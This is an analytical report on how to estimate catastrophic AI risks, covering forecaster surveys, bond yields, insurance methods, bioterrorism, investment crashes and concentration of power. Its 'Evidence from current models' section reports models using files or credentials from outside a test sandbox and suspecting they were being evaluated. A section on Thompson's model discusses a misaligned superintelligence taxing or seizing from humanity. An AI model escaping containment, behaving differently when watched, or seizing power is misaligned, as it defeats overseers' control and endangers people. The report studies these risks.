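Here a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths amount to a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expects one very expensive cyberattack could therefore give the same answer as an expert who fears a pandemic. The 21.5 percent cannot replace the forecasting panel's 1 percent in a model of extinction, because most of the events it covers would leave almost everyone alive.

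The probabilities for different risks also overlap, because a single disaster could involve dangerous capabilities, a cyberattack and reckless competition. If the 18 risks were independent, with a 10 percent chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent.

These experts thought that cost-effective measures would cut several of the worst risks by around half (right-hand column). But they had only a one-sentence definition of those measures, so each may have imagined a different package.

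### Experts against skilled forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 experts and superforecasters together in a tournament on threats to humanity. The AI experts put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 percent, while the superforecasters put it at about 2 percent. The participants had incentives to offer their best arguments and four months to discuss them, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's mind.

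Part of the gap may reflect who chooses to study the subject. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In February 2026, 59 attendees who shared their answers on the movement's online forum gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying it, but people who study it may also find good reasons to worry, and a survey cannot separate these two effects.

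The Forecasting Research Institute later chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to work out why. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group predicted a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics predicted 0.12 percent. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous may therefore be about how soon the harm would come.

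The sceptics have underestimated the speed of AI progress. The institute compared the tournament's forecasts with the results once 38 questions had known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

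Later forecasts also seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that implies about a 7 percent chance by November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI.

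Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were too optimistic about green technology, so overall accuracy gives no reason to trust the more worried group more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views about extinction. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that continued existing trends, and such a formula doesn't help estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

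Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one experiment, college graduates put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Experts are used to numbers and may be less sensitive to this, but nobody has shown how much less. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

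### What a p(doom) leaves out

Public figures disagree even more widely than the panels. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates of p(doom) from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent, Geoffrey Hinton at 50 and Dario Amodei between 10 and 25. They then show that different beliefs can produce the same total. In their formula, a 50 percent chance at every step gives a p(doom) of 19 percent. So does certainty that transformative AI will arrive, combined with a 30 percent chance of takeover, a 30 percent chance that its goals are wrong and a 50 percent chance that it cannot later correct them. Better evidence about whether the technology will arrive would teach someone with the first set of beliefs a great deal, but someone with the second is already certain of that and would want to know whether people could keep control. Growiec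 and Prettner chose these inputs themselves because they know of no survey that has asked experts about the separate steps.

On Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, the average estimated probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent in March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that. But the scoring gives users no reason to report their true opinion on this question. If humanity dies out, nobody will check the scores, so users who want points do best by predicting survival.

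### What bond prices can reveal

Investors put money behind their predictions, and a price combines the views of many of them. In a 2023 working paper, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if markets expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would already be higher. The real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation. In the standard model of saving it is:

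r = ρ + γg + h

Here ρ is people's impatience, γ is the risk aversion coefficient, g is consumption growth and h is the yearly chance of extinction. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save for then, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. People who expect to die before then have even less reason to save. Expecting either explosive growth or extinction therefore raises interest rates, so an observer can look for signs of either without first deciding which is more likely.

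With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and growth of 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If everyone expected growth of 10 percent, it would be 11 percent. Nobody is certain of such growth, however, and a modest probability has a much smaller effect. Suppose consumption may start growing at 10 percent a year in ten years' time, or humanity may go extinct at some point before a 30-year bond is due. The same model gives these increases in the bond's yearly real rate:

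| Probability | Explosive growth from year 10 | Extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.14 points | +0.17 points |
| 20% | +0.6 points | +0.7 points |
| 50% | +1.7 points | +2.3 points |

The effect is small because the bond keeps its full value in every future where neither happens. A 5 percent chance of extinction lowers the price of a 30-year bond by 5 percent, which raises its yield by about a sixth of a percentage point. Yields can move that much in a month for unrelated reasons. Bond prices can show that investors as a whole are not nearly certain of a transformation, but it is hard to tell from them whether investors see a 5 percent risk of extinction or none.

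Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real rates in different countries tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, which supports the growth half of the theory. Because rates were low at the time, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds then paid about 1.5 percent above inflation, and by late 2025 they paid about 2.5 percent. In the model above, a one-in-three chance of explosive growth would account for the whole rise, but government deficits, central bank policy, or heavy borrowing to build data centres might also explain it.

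Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, two MIT economists, tried in 2025 to separate AI from these other causes by looking at yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In an economic model like the one above, that means investors came to expect less growth, or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Someone who believed each release was a step towards transformation would not have predicted either change. But an event study measures only how investors react to surprises. If they had expected a better model than the one released, they would have lowered their forecasts even though AI had advanced. Investors who feared for their jobs might also have saved more, which lowers yields too.

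Extinction poses a special problem because nobody can collect on a bet that it will happen. An investor who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years should think a 30-year bond about 10 percent overpriced. Selling it short brings no profit if humanity survives, since the bond pays in full, and no usable profit if it doesn't. The investor gains only if other people become frightened before extinction, so professional investors have little reason to push the price down to match their own fears. A household could act on the belief by borrowing heavily and spending the money before extinction, but few people would do that over a 5 or 10 percent risk, and banks limit how much they can borrow.

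Market prices are better evidence about growth than about extinction, because investors who bet correctly on growth live to spend their winnings. But investors who expect a boom can buy shares in AI companies instead of selling bonds, and share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises future profits while higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

### Would a misaligned superintelligence kill people?

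*Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson, explains why a misaligned superintelligence might spare people. He assumes that the AI gives no weight to human welfare, wants resources and is stronger than any government, and asks whether killing or robbing people would serve its purposes.

In his main case, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can escape. It can seize everything people have, after which they produce little, or it can take a regular share and leave them enough reason to keep working. Suppose seizure yields 100 this year and 10 in each later year, while taxation yields 40 every year. If the AI values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, taxation is worth 800 in total and seizure 290. Taxation is better as long as it values next year's income at more than two-thirds of this year's:

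minimum patience = (100 − 40) / (100 − 10) = 0.67

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He compares it to a dictator who protects the economy he lives off. Training AI to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers have suggested to make it less likely to seek power, could therefore backfire if the AI became dominant anyway.

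Rival superintelligences would help people further, since an AI that took too much from them would lose them to a competitor. If an AI had only one chance to take what people produce, they could produce barely enough to live on and demand payment before producing more. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient.

His conclusion depends on human work being worth more to the AI than the land, energy and materials that people use up. If the AI could seize everything and earn 50 a year by running robots on the same resources, seizure would be worth 1,050 and taxation still only 800. A more patient AI would then have even more reason to seize. Thompson answers that the AI would do better to leave routine work to people and use its own computing power for harder problems. That shows people would have something to trade,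 but not that they would earn enough to live on. American horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but they cost more to feed than their work was worth, and their number fell from more than 20 million to about 3 million by 1960. An AI that can build more computers and robots would also have less and less need to save its computing power for harder problems.

The model also leaves out the ruler's fear of being overthrown. A ruler may tax peaceful subjects and still destroy those it sees as a threat, and people who had built one superintelligence could try to build another. The AI might only need to disarm them, but Thompson's argument gives no reason to expect it to do no more than that.

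Even if he is right, the survey numbers might not need to change much. Permanent rule by an AI that taxes or enslaves people is "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so it would count in Grace's question. His point would matter more for a model of extinction such as Jones's. Growiec and Prettner's formula treats every misaligned takeover as doom. If only half of them ended in extinction, and the chance at each step were even, the risk would be about 9 percent instead of 19.

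### Evidence from current models

Developers have direct evidence about their existing systems. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

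This is compatible with the forecasts, because the panel's median expert put the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 at no more than 1 percent even under rapid progress. Most of the risk in the panel's answers comes after 2030, from systems that nobody can test yet. A large improvement between two models is mildly reassuring about those systems, but it would be more reassuring if the newer model had not suspected it was being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

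The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions whose answers, learned before 2030, would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close about 1 point of the 20-point gap between them.

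## How are losses short of extinction estimated?

Insurers routinely cover disasters short of human extinction and learn from the resulting claims. Extinction would leave no one to collect. AI catastrophes have no claims history, so Carpenter and colleagues propose written scenarios as a substitute.

Besides extinction, the losses often cited in policy arguments include mass killing by terrorists with AI's help, a financial crash, and an economy owned and controlled by a handful of people. Humanity would survive all of these, but some would be harder to recover from than others.

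### Frequency times severity

Insurers describe a rare disaster with two numbers. Frequency is how often they expect it to happen, and severity is the average loss when it does. Multiplying them gives the expected annual loss, which is $200 million for a $10 billion disaster that happens once in 50 years.

Past events are a poor guide to either number if the worst has not happened yet. Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term "the Lucretius problem" for the mistake of treating the worst event in memory as the worst one possible. Before September 2001, the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States was the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000.

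Their procedure in *Dark Speculation* has six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario that describes who does what, where and when.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely the scenario is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency multiplies frequency by severity for the real and the imagined disasters and adds up the results.
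5. It publishes the scenario and the new estimates.
6. It writes another scenario and starts again.

Suppose the agency has finished three rounds, and the underwriters have returned these (invented) figures:

| Disaster | Frequency | Severity | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failures of kinds that have already happened | 2 a year | $50 million | $100 million |
| Nerve agent attack on a subway, planned with AI | Once in 200 years | $5 billion | $25 million |
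| Week-long failure of a large cloud provider | Once in 25 years | $20 billion | $800 million |
| AI-run cyberattack on a regional power grid | Once in 100 years | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| All of them | | | $1.9 billion |

An analyst who counted only past events would put the expected loss at $100 million, about a nineteenth of the total. But the total depends on the underwriters' guesses. If the grid attack were ten times as frequent as they thought, the total would be $10.9 billion, and if it were a tenth as frequent, the total would be $1 billion. Analysts could correct such an error from experience only very slowly, because in about 95 years out of 100 none of the three imagined disasters would happen.

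The scenarios can be useful even if the numbers are wrong, because a well-written one shows where somebody could have stopped the disaster, for instance when the attacker asked an AI for help or needed a laboratory. However, Carpenter and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI might prefer harms that people have not imagined and are not watching for, so the agency may need to keep some of its scenarios secret.

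### What terrorism insurance shows

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the US government run an exercise of this kind for AI, modelled on its terrorism insurance programme. After the September 11 attacks, many people thought terrorism could not be insured against, so Congress passed a law in 2002 requiring insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. Insurers pay losses up to a threshold, and the government pays most of the rest, which it can later recover partly or wholly through surcharges on premiums.

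Since 2016, the Treasury has also sent insurers a yearly questionnaire, the "data call". All but the smallest have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90 percent do. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer works out what it and the government would each owe. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

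The whole insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year, and it reaches far more companies than a private exercise could. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The programme's low cost and high participation are strong reasons to copy it.

The precedent covers only half of the method, though. The Treasury mainly asks how much a given attack would cost, not how likely it is. Insurers can answer the first question well because they know what buildings and interrupted business are worth, but they know much less about how many people are planning such an attack. The frequency of deliberate harm is especially hard to estimate because attackers choose their targets. If the government guards data centres better, terrorists may attack something else, and one successful method may inspire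 imitators. *Dark Speculation* instead uses a simple model in which disasters strike at random at a constant rate, and acknowledges that this is unrealistic.

This matters for the claim by Carpenter and colleagues that the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI. It could do so only if insurers could call a scenario far-fetched, which they can't do if they are asked only about costs. An AI version would have to include a question about probability too. Nobody has been able to test the cost estimates against a real disaster, since the terrorism programme paid no claims in its first two decades.

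They also consider the objection that an AI catastrophe could be far larger than a terrorist attack and could set off others around the world. They reply that a bioweapon or cyberattack does much the same damage whether or not AI helped create it, so insurers could reuse what they already know. That is persuasive for attacks, but no insurance policy covers a permanent loss of control over AI, so insurers have no experience with that risk to draw on.

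### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Insurers have so far tended to reduce their coverage of AI risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. EconoFact, an economics website, reports that the largest AI companies cannot buy as much insurance as they would like. Claims against the industry are already substantial, and in 2025 a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million to the victims of a crash that involved Tesla's Autopilot.

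Missing data is one reason for caution. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Washington think tank CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one that collects aviation safety reports. It warns that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could price the risk but had no good way to verify that customers were reducing it.

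Insurers are also reluctant to cover AI because its failures may all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay close to $100 million every year. If instead all 10,000 use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance per year that a flaw in it harms everyone, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of 100 on average. Few insurers could survive that year. They would therefore avoid the second arrangement even though its expected loss is the same, so their reluctance is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

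Catastrophe bonds could spread such a loss among many investors, who lend money at a high interest rate and lose it if a specified disaster happens. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes that AI developers pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent rating of their safety practices. The surcharge would probably change developers' behaviour very little. Three extra percentage points on a $500 million bond would be $15 million a year, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer spends on computing. The bond's price would be more useful, because it would show roughly how likely investors thought the disaster was.

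Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory government programme that would charge developers for the risk they create, but notes that neither governments nor companies could pay for an existential loss.

### Bioterrorism before AI

In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh cites a study that found only 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. They killed 9 people and injured 806. A religious group caused 751 of the injuries in 1984 by contaminating salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, and the anthrax letters of 2001 caused 5 of the deaths.

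Using these figures as frequency and severity gives 0.66 attacks a year with 0.27 deaths each, or 0.18 deaths a year. At $10 million a life, the worldwide loss is $1.8 million a year, less than half of what the US government spends on running its terrorism insurance programme.

Budgeting for bioterrorism on that basis would be a mistake, even if technology had stood still. If there were a 6 percent chance every year of an attack that killed 10,000 people, the average would be 600 deaths a year, more than 3,000 times the figure from the record. There would still be a 5 percent chance of getting through 50 years without such an attack, so a 50-year record is too short to rule out that level of risk with much confidence.

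AI could make the record even less useful. Leigh concludes that would-be attackers lacked ability more than motivation, since they kept trying with whatever they had. Carpenter and colleagues describe Holden Karnofsky's argument that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. Suppose that 1 adult in 100,000 has the knowledge, 1 in a million has the wish, and the two are unrelated. Among 6 billion adults, the expected number with both is 0.06, so there is probably nobody. If AI gave the knowledge to 1 adult in 1,000, the expected number would be 6. Data on attacks from 1970 to 2019 cannot reflect that change, because hardly anybody had both then.

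The evidence on whether AI has already had this effect is incomplete. In a 2024 exercise at RAND, a research organisation, teams who played terrorists planned biological attacks about equally well with and without a language model. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so that result is no longer very reassuring. However, attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, and AI can also help defenders detect outbreaks and design vaccines. A useful estimate now requires testing how much current models help untrained people, and then judging the other obstacles separately.

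### An investment crash

A crash in AI investment is much easier to estimate because economies have been through similar ones. According to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), the largest cloud companies will probably invest about $800 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment at 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2026 and 2.8 percent in 2028, which would be within the 2 to 5 percent range where earlier technology booms peaked. Bloomberg's *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter* (2026) cites analysts who expect worldwide spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2026 and reach $1.5 trillion in 2027.

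The Clark Center at the University of Chicago polled its panel of finance experts on whether the amount of money invested in AI endangers the wider economy. Its Forum published an article about the question in September 2026, and Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) published some of the answers. John Cochrane disagreed because he thinks the biggest dangers are shocks that hit many industries together, such as a war or a financial crisis. Loretta Mester agreed, pointing to the growing debts of the cloud companies. Steve Kaplan also agreed that there is a risk, but thought the expected benefits were so high that the gamble was "extremely favorable".

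The panel also considered "circular financing", in which, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on its chips. Darrell Duffie thought such deals make the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker thought they make it safer, because the losses would fall on technology companies rather than banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey was uncertain, but noted that the deals are small compared with the cash that the chipmaker Nvidia earns.

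Both effects are possible, and their balance depends on debts that outsiders cannot fully see. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that companies often disclose the terms poorly and might pledge the same asset more than once, according to Quartz (2026). *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's finding that companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October. Their commitments could exceed $3 trillion, including guarantees and leases that have yet to begin. In the Fed's autumn survey, 87 percent of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May.

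Estimates of the damage are moderate. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects a pullback to reduce US growth by about 0.3 percentage points without causing a recession, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Much of the equipment comes from abroad, so Taiwan and South Korea would be hurt more than the US. If AI investment fell by half, spending would drop by 0.9 percent of US GDP, but if two-thirds of that spending went to imports, US output would fall by only 0.3 percent.

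Falling share prices would add to the damage. Fortune (2025) quotes an estimate by Oxford Economics that technology shares might fall by about 25 percent, and reports that American households own shares worth about 2.5 times their yearly disposable income. If 40 percent of those shares were in technology companies, such a fall would reduce households' wealth by a quarter of a year's disposable income. If households spent 3 cents less a year for every dollar lost, consumption would fall by roughly half a percent of GDP. A crash that also caused lenders to fail would be much worse. The US recession that began in 2007 cut output by about 4 percent, and output took more than three years to return to its earlier peak.

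Investors are most likely to lose their money if AI is less profitable than they hoped, whereas the other disasters are most likely if AI becomes extremely capable. A precaution against investor losses may therefore do nothing to prevent the other disasters, and vice versa.

### Concentration with falling output

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a tail risk in which people keep control of AI but very few people do. He does not estimate its probability, so in the terms of *Dark Speculation* he has written the scenario and the underwriters have yet to reply. Three mechanisms drive it:

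- **Economic and political power.** A few AI companies supply much of the world's mental labour and absorb other industries. Governments protect them for the sake of growth and national security, and the companies gain enough leverage to threaten countries by cutting them off.
- **The end of mutual dependence.** Rulers and owners have always needed workers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people something to bargain with. Once machines can do both jobs, elites have less reason to support public education, democracy or a basic income.
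- **Declining human skills.** People who expect AI to outperform them invest less in learning, and have fewer skilled people to learn from.

The third mechanism helps explain how output could fall even though AI is useful. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and an AI system 70, so companies keep the worker. If people then stop learning and a typical worker produces only 60, companies switch to the AI. The AI has not improved, but output per job has fallen from 100 to 70. A company could prevent this by training its workers, but they might take their new skills to a competitor, so each company has reason to pay for too little training.

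There are good reasons to doubt the scenario. Carvalho acknowledges that the first mechanism depends on advanced AI staying expensive and hard to copy. The third requires AI to discourage learning more than it helps people learn. The second seems the most robust because it requires only machines that can replace most workers and soldiers, no matter how many companies sell them.

The 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe from concentration of power at 18 percent, but that estimate also covers events much milder than this scenario, so it does not show how likely the scenario is.

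### Which losses can people repair?

These losses can be put on a common scale, although the figures are very rough. Suppose AI doubles a country's output, but 1 percent of people receive 90 percent of it. Everyone else then consumes about a fifth of what they do today. With Jones's utility function, average wellbeing falls by 65 percent if the risk aversion coefficient (γ) is 2, and by 26 percent with log utility.

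Leigh's formula can then add up the losses over time. The table shows how many years of present wellbeing each disaster would destroy at γ = 2 and a discount rate of 1 percent.

| Disaster in one country | Years of national wellbeing lost |
|---|---|
| Crash that lowers consumption by 3 percent for three years | 0.015 |
| Attack that kills 1 million of 340 million people | 0.1 |
| Concentration, with a 10 percent chance each year that it ends | 6 |
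| Concentration, with a 1 percent chance each year that it ends | 33 |
| Concentration that never ends | 65 |
| Extinction | 100 |

A crash of this size, even if certain, would be no worse than a chance of extinction below 1 in 6,000. The average understates the harm to people who lose their jobs and never fully recover, but counting them properly would not close so large a gap. The loss from permanent concentration is comparable to that from extinction. The estimate of 65 years is probably too high, because poverty is almost as bad as death under Jones's formula, but log utility still gives 26 years.

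Kaplan's reasoning is sound for a crash. If a loss is limited and recoverable, it makes sense to compare it directly with the expected gains. Governments can prepare by requiring lenders to hold more capital and companies to disclose their debts, and they have little reason to slow the technology itself. A biological attack would be irreversible for its victims, though society would recover. Leigh recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new diseases and preparing vaccines that can be adapted quickly. Most of these measures would also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if an attack is much less likely than people fear.

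The important question about concentration is how easily people could end it. They have done so in the past, partly because elites feared strikes and revolutions. Carvalho notes that the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution led rich countries to build welfare states. His second mechanism would remove that pressure, and with it economists' usual remedy for lost jobs, compensating the losers afterwards. People who promise to share the gains later have little reason to do so once they no longer need anyone's labour or votes. The remedies Carvalho emphasises, competition policy and changes to political institutions, would therefore have to come while ordinary people still have bargaining power.

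The danger of concentration is also a reason to slow a race between developers through a common rule rather than a merger, because a merger would put the technology in fewer hands.
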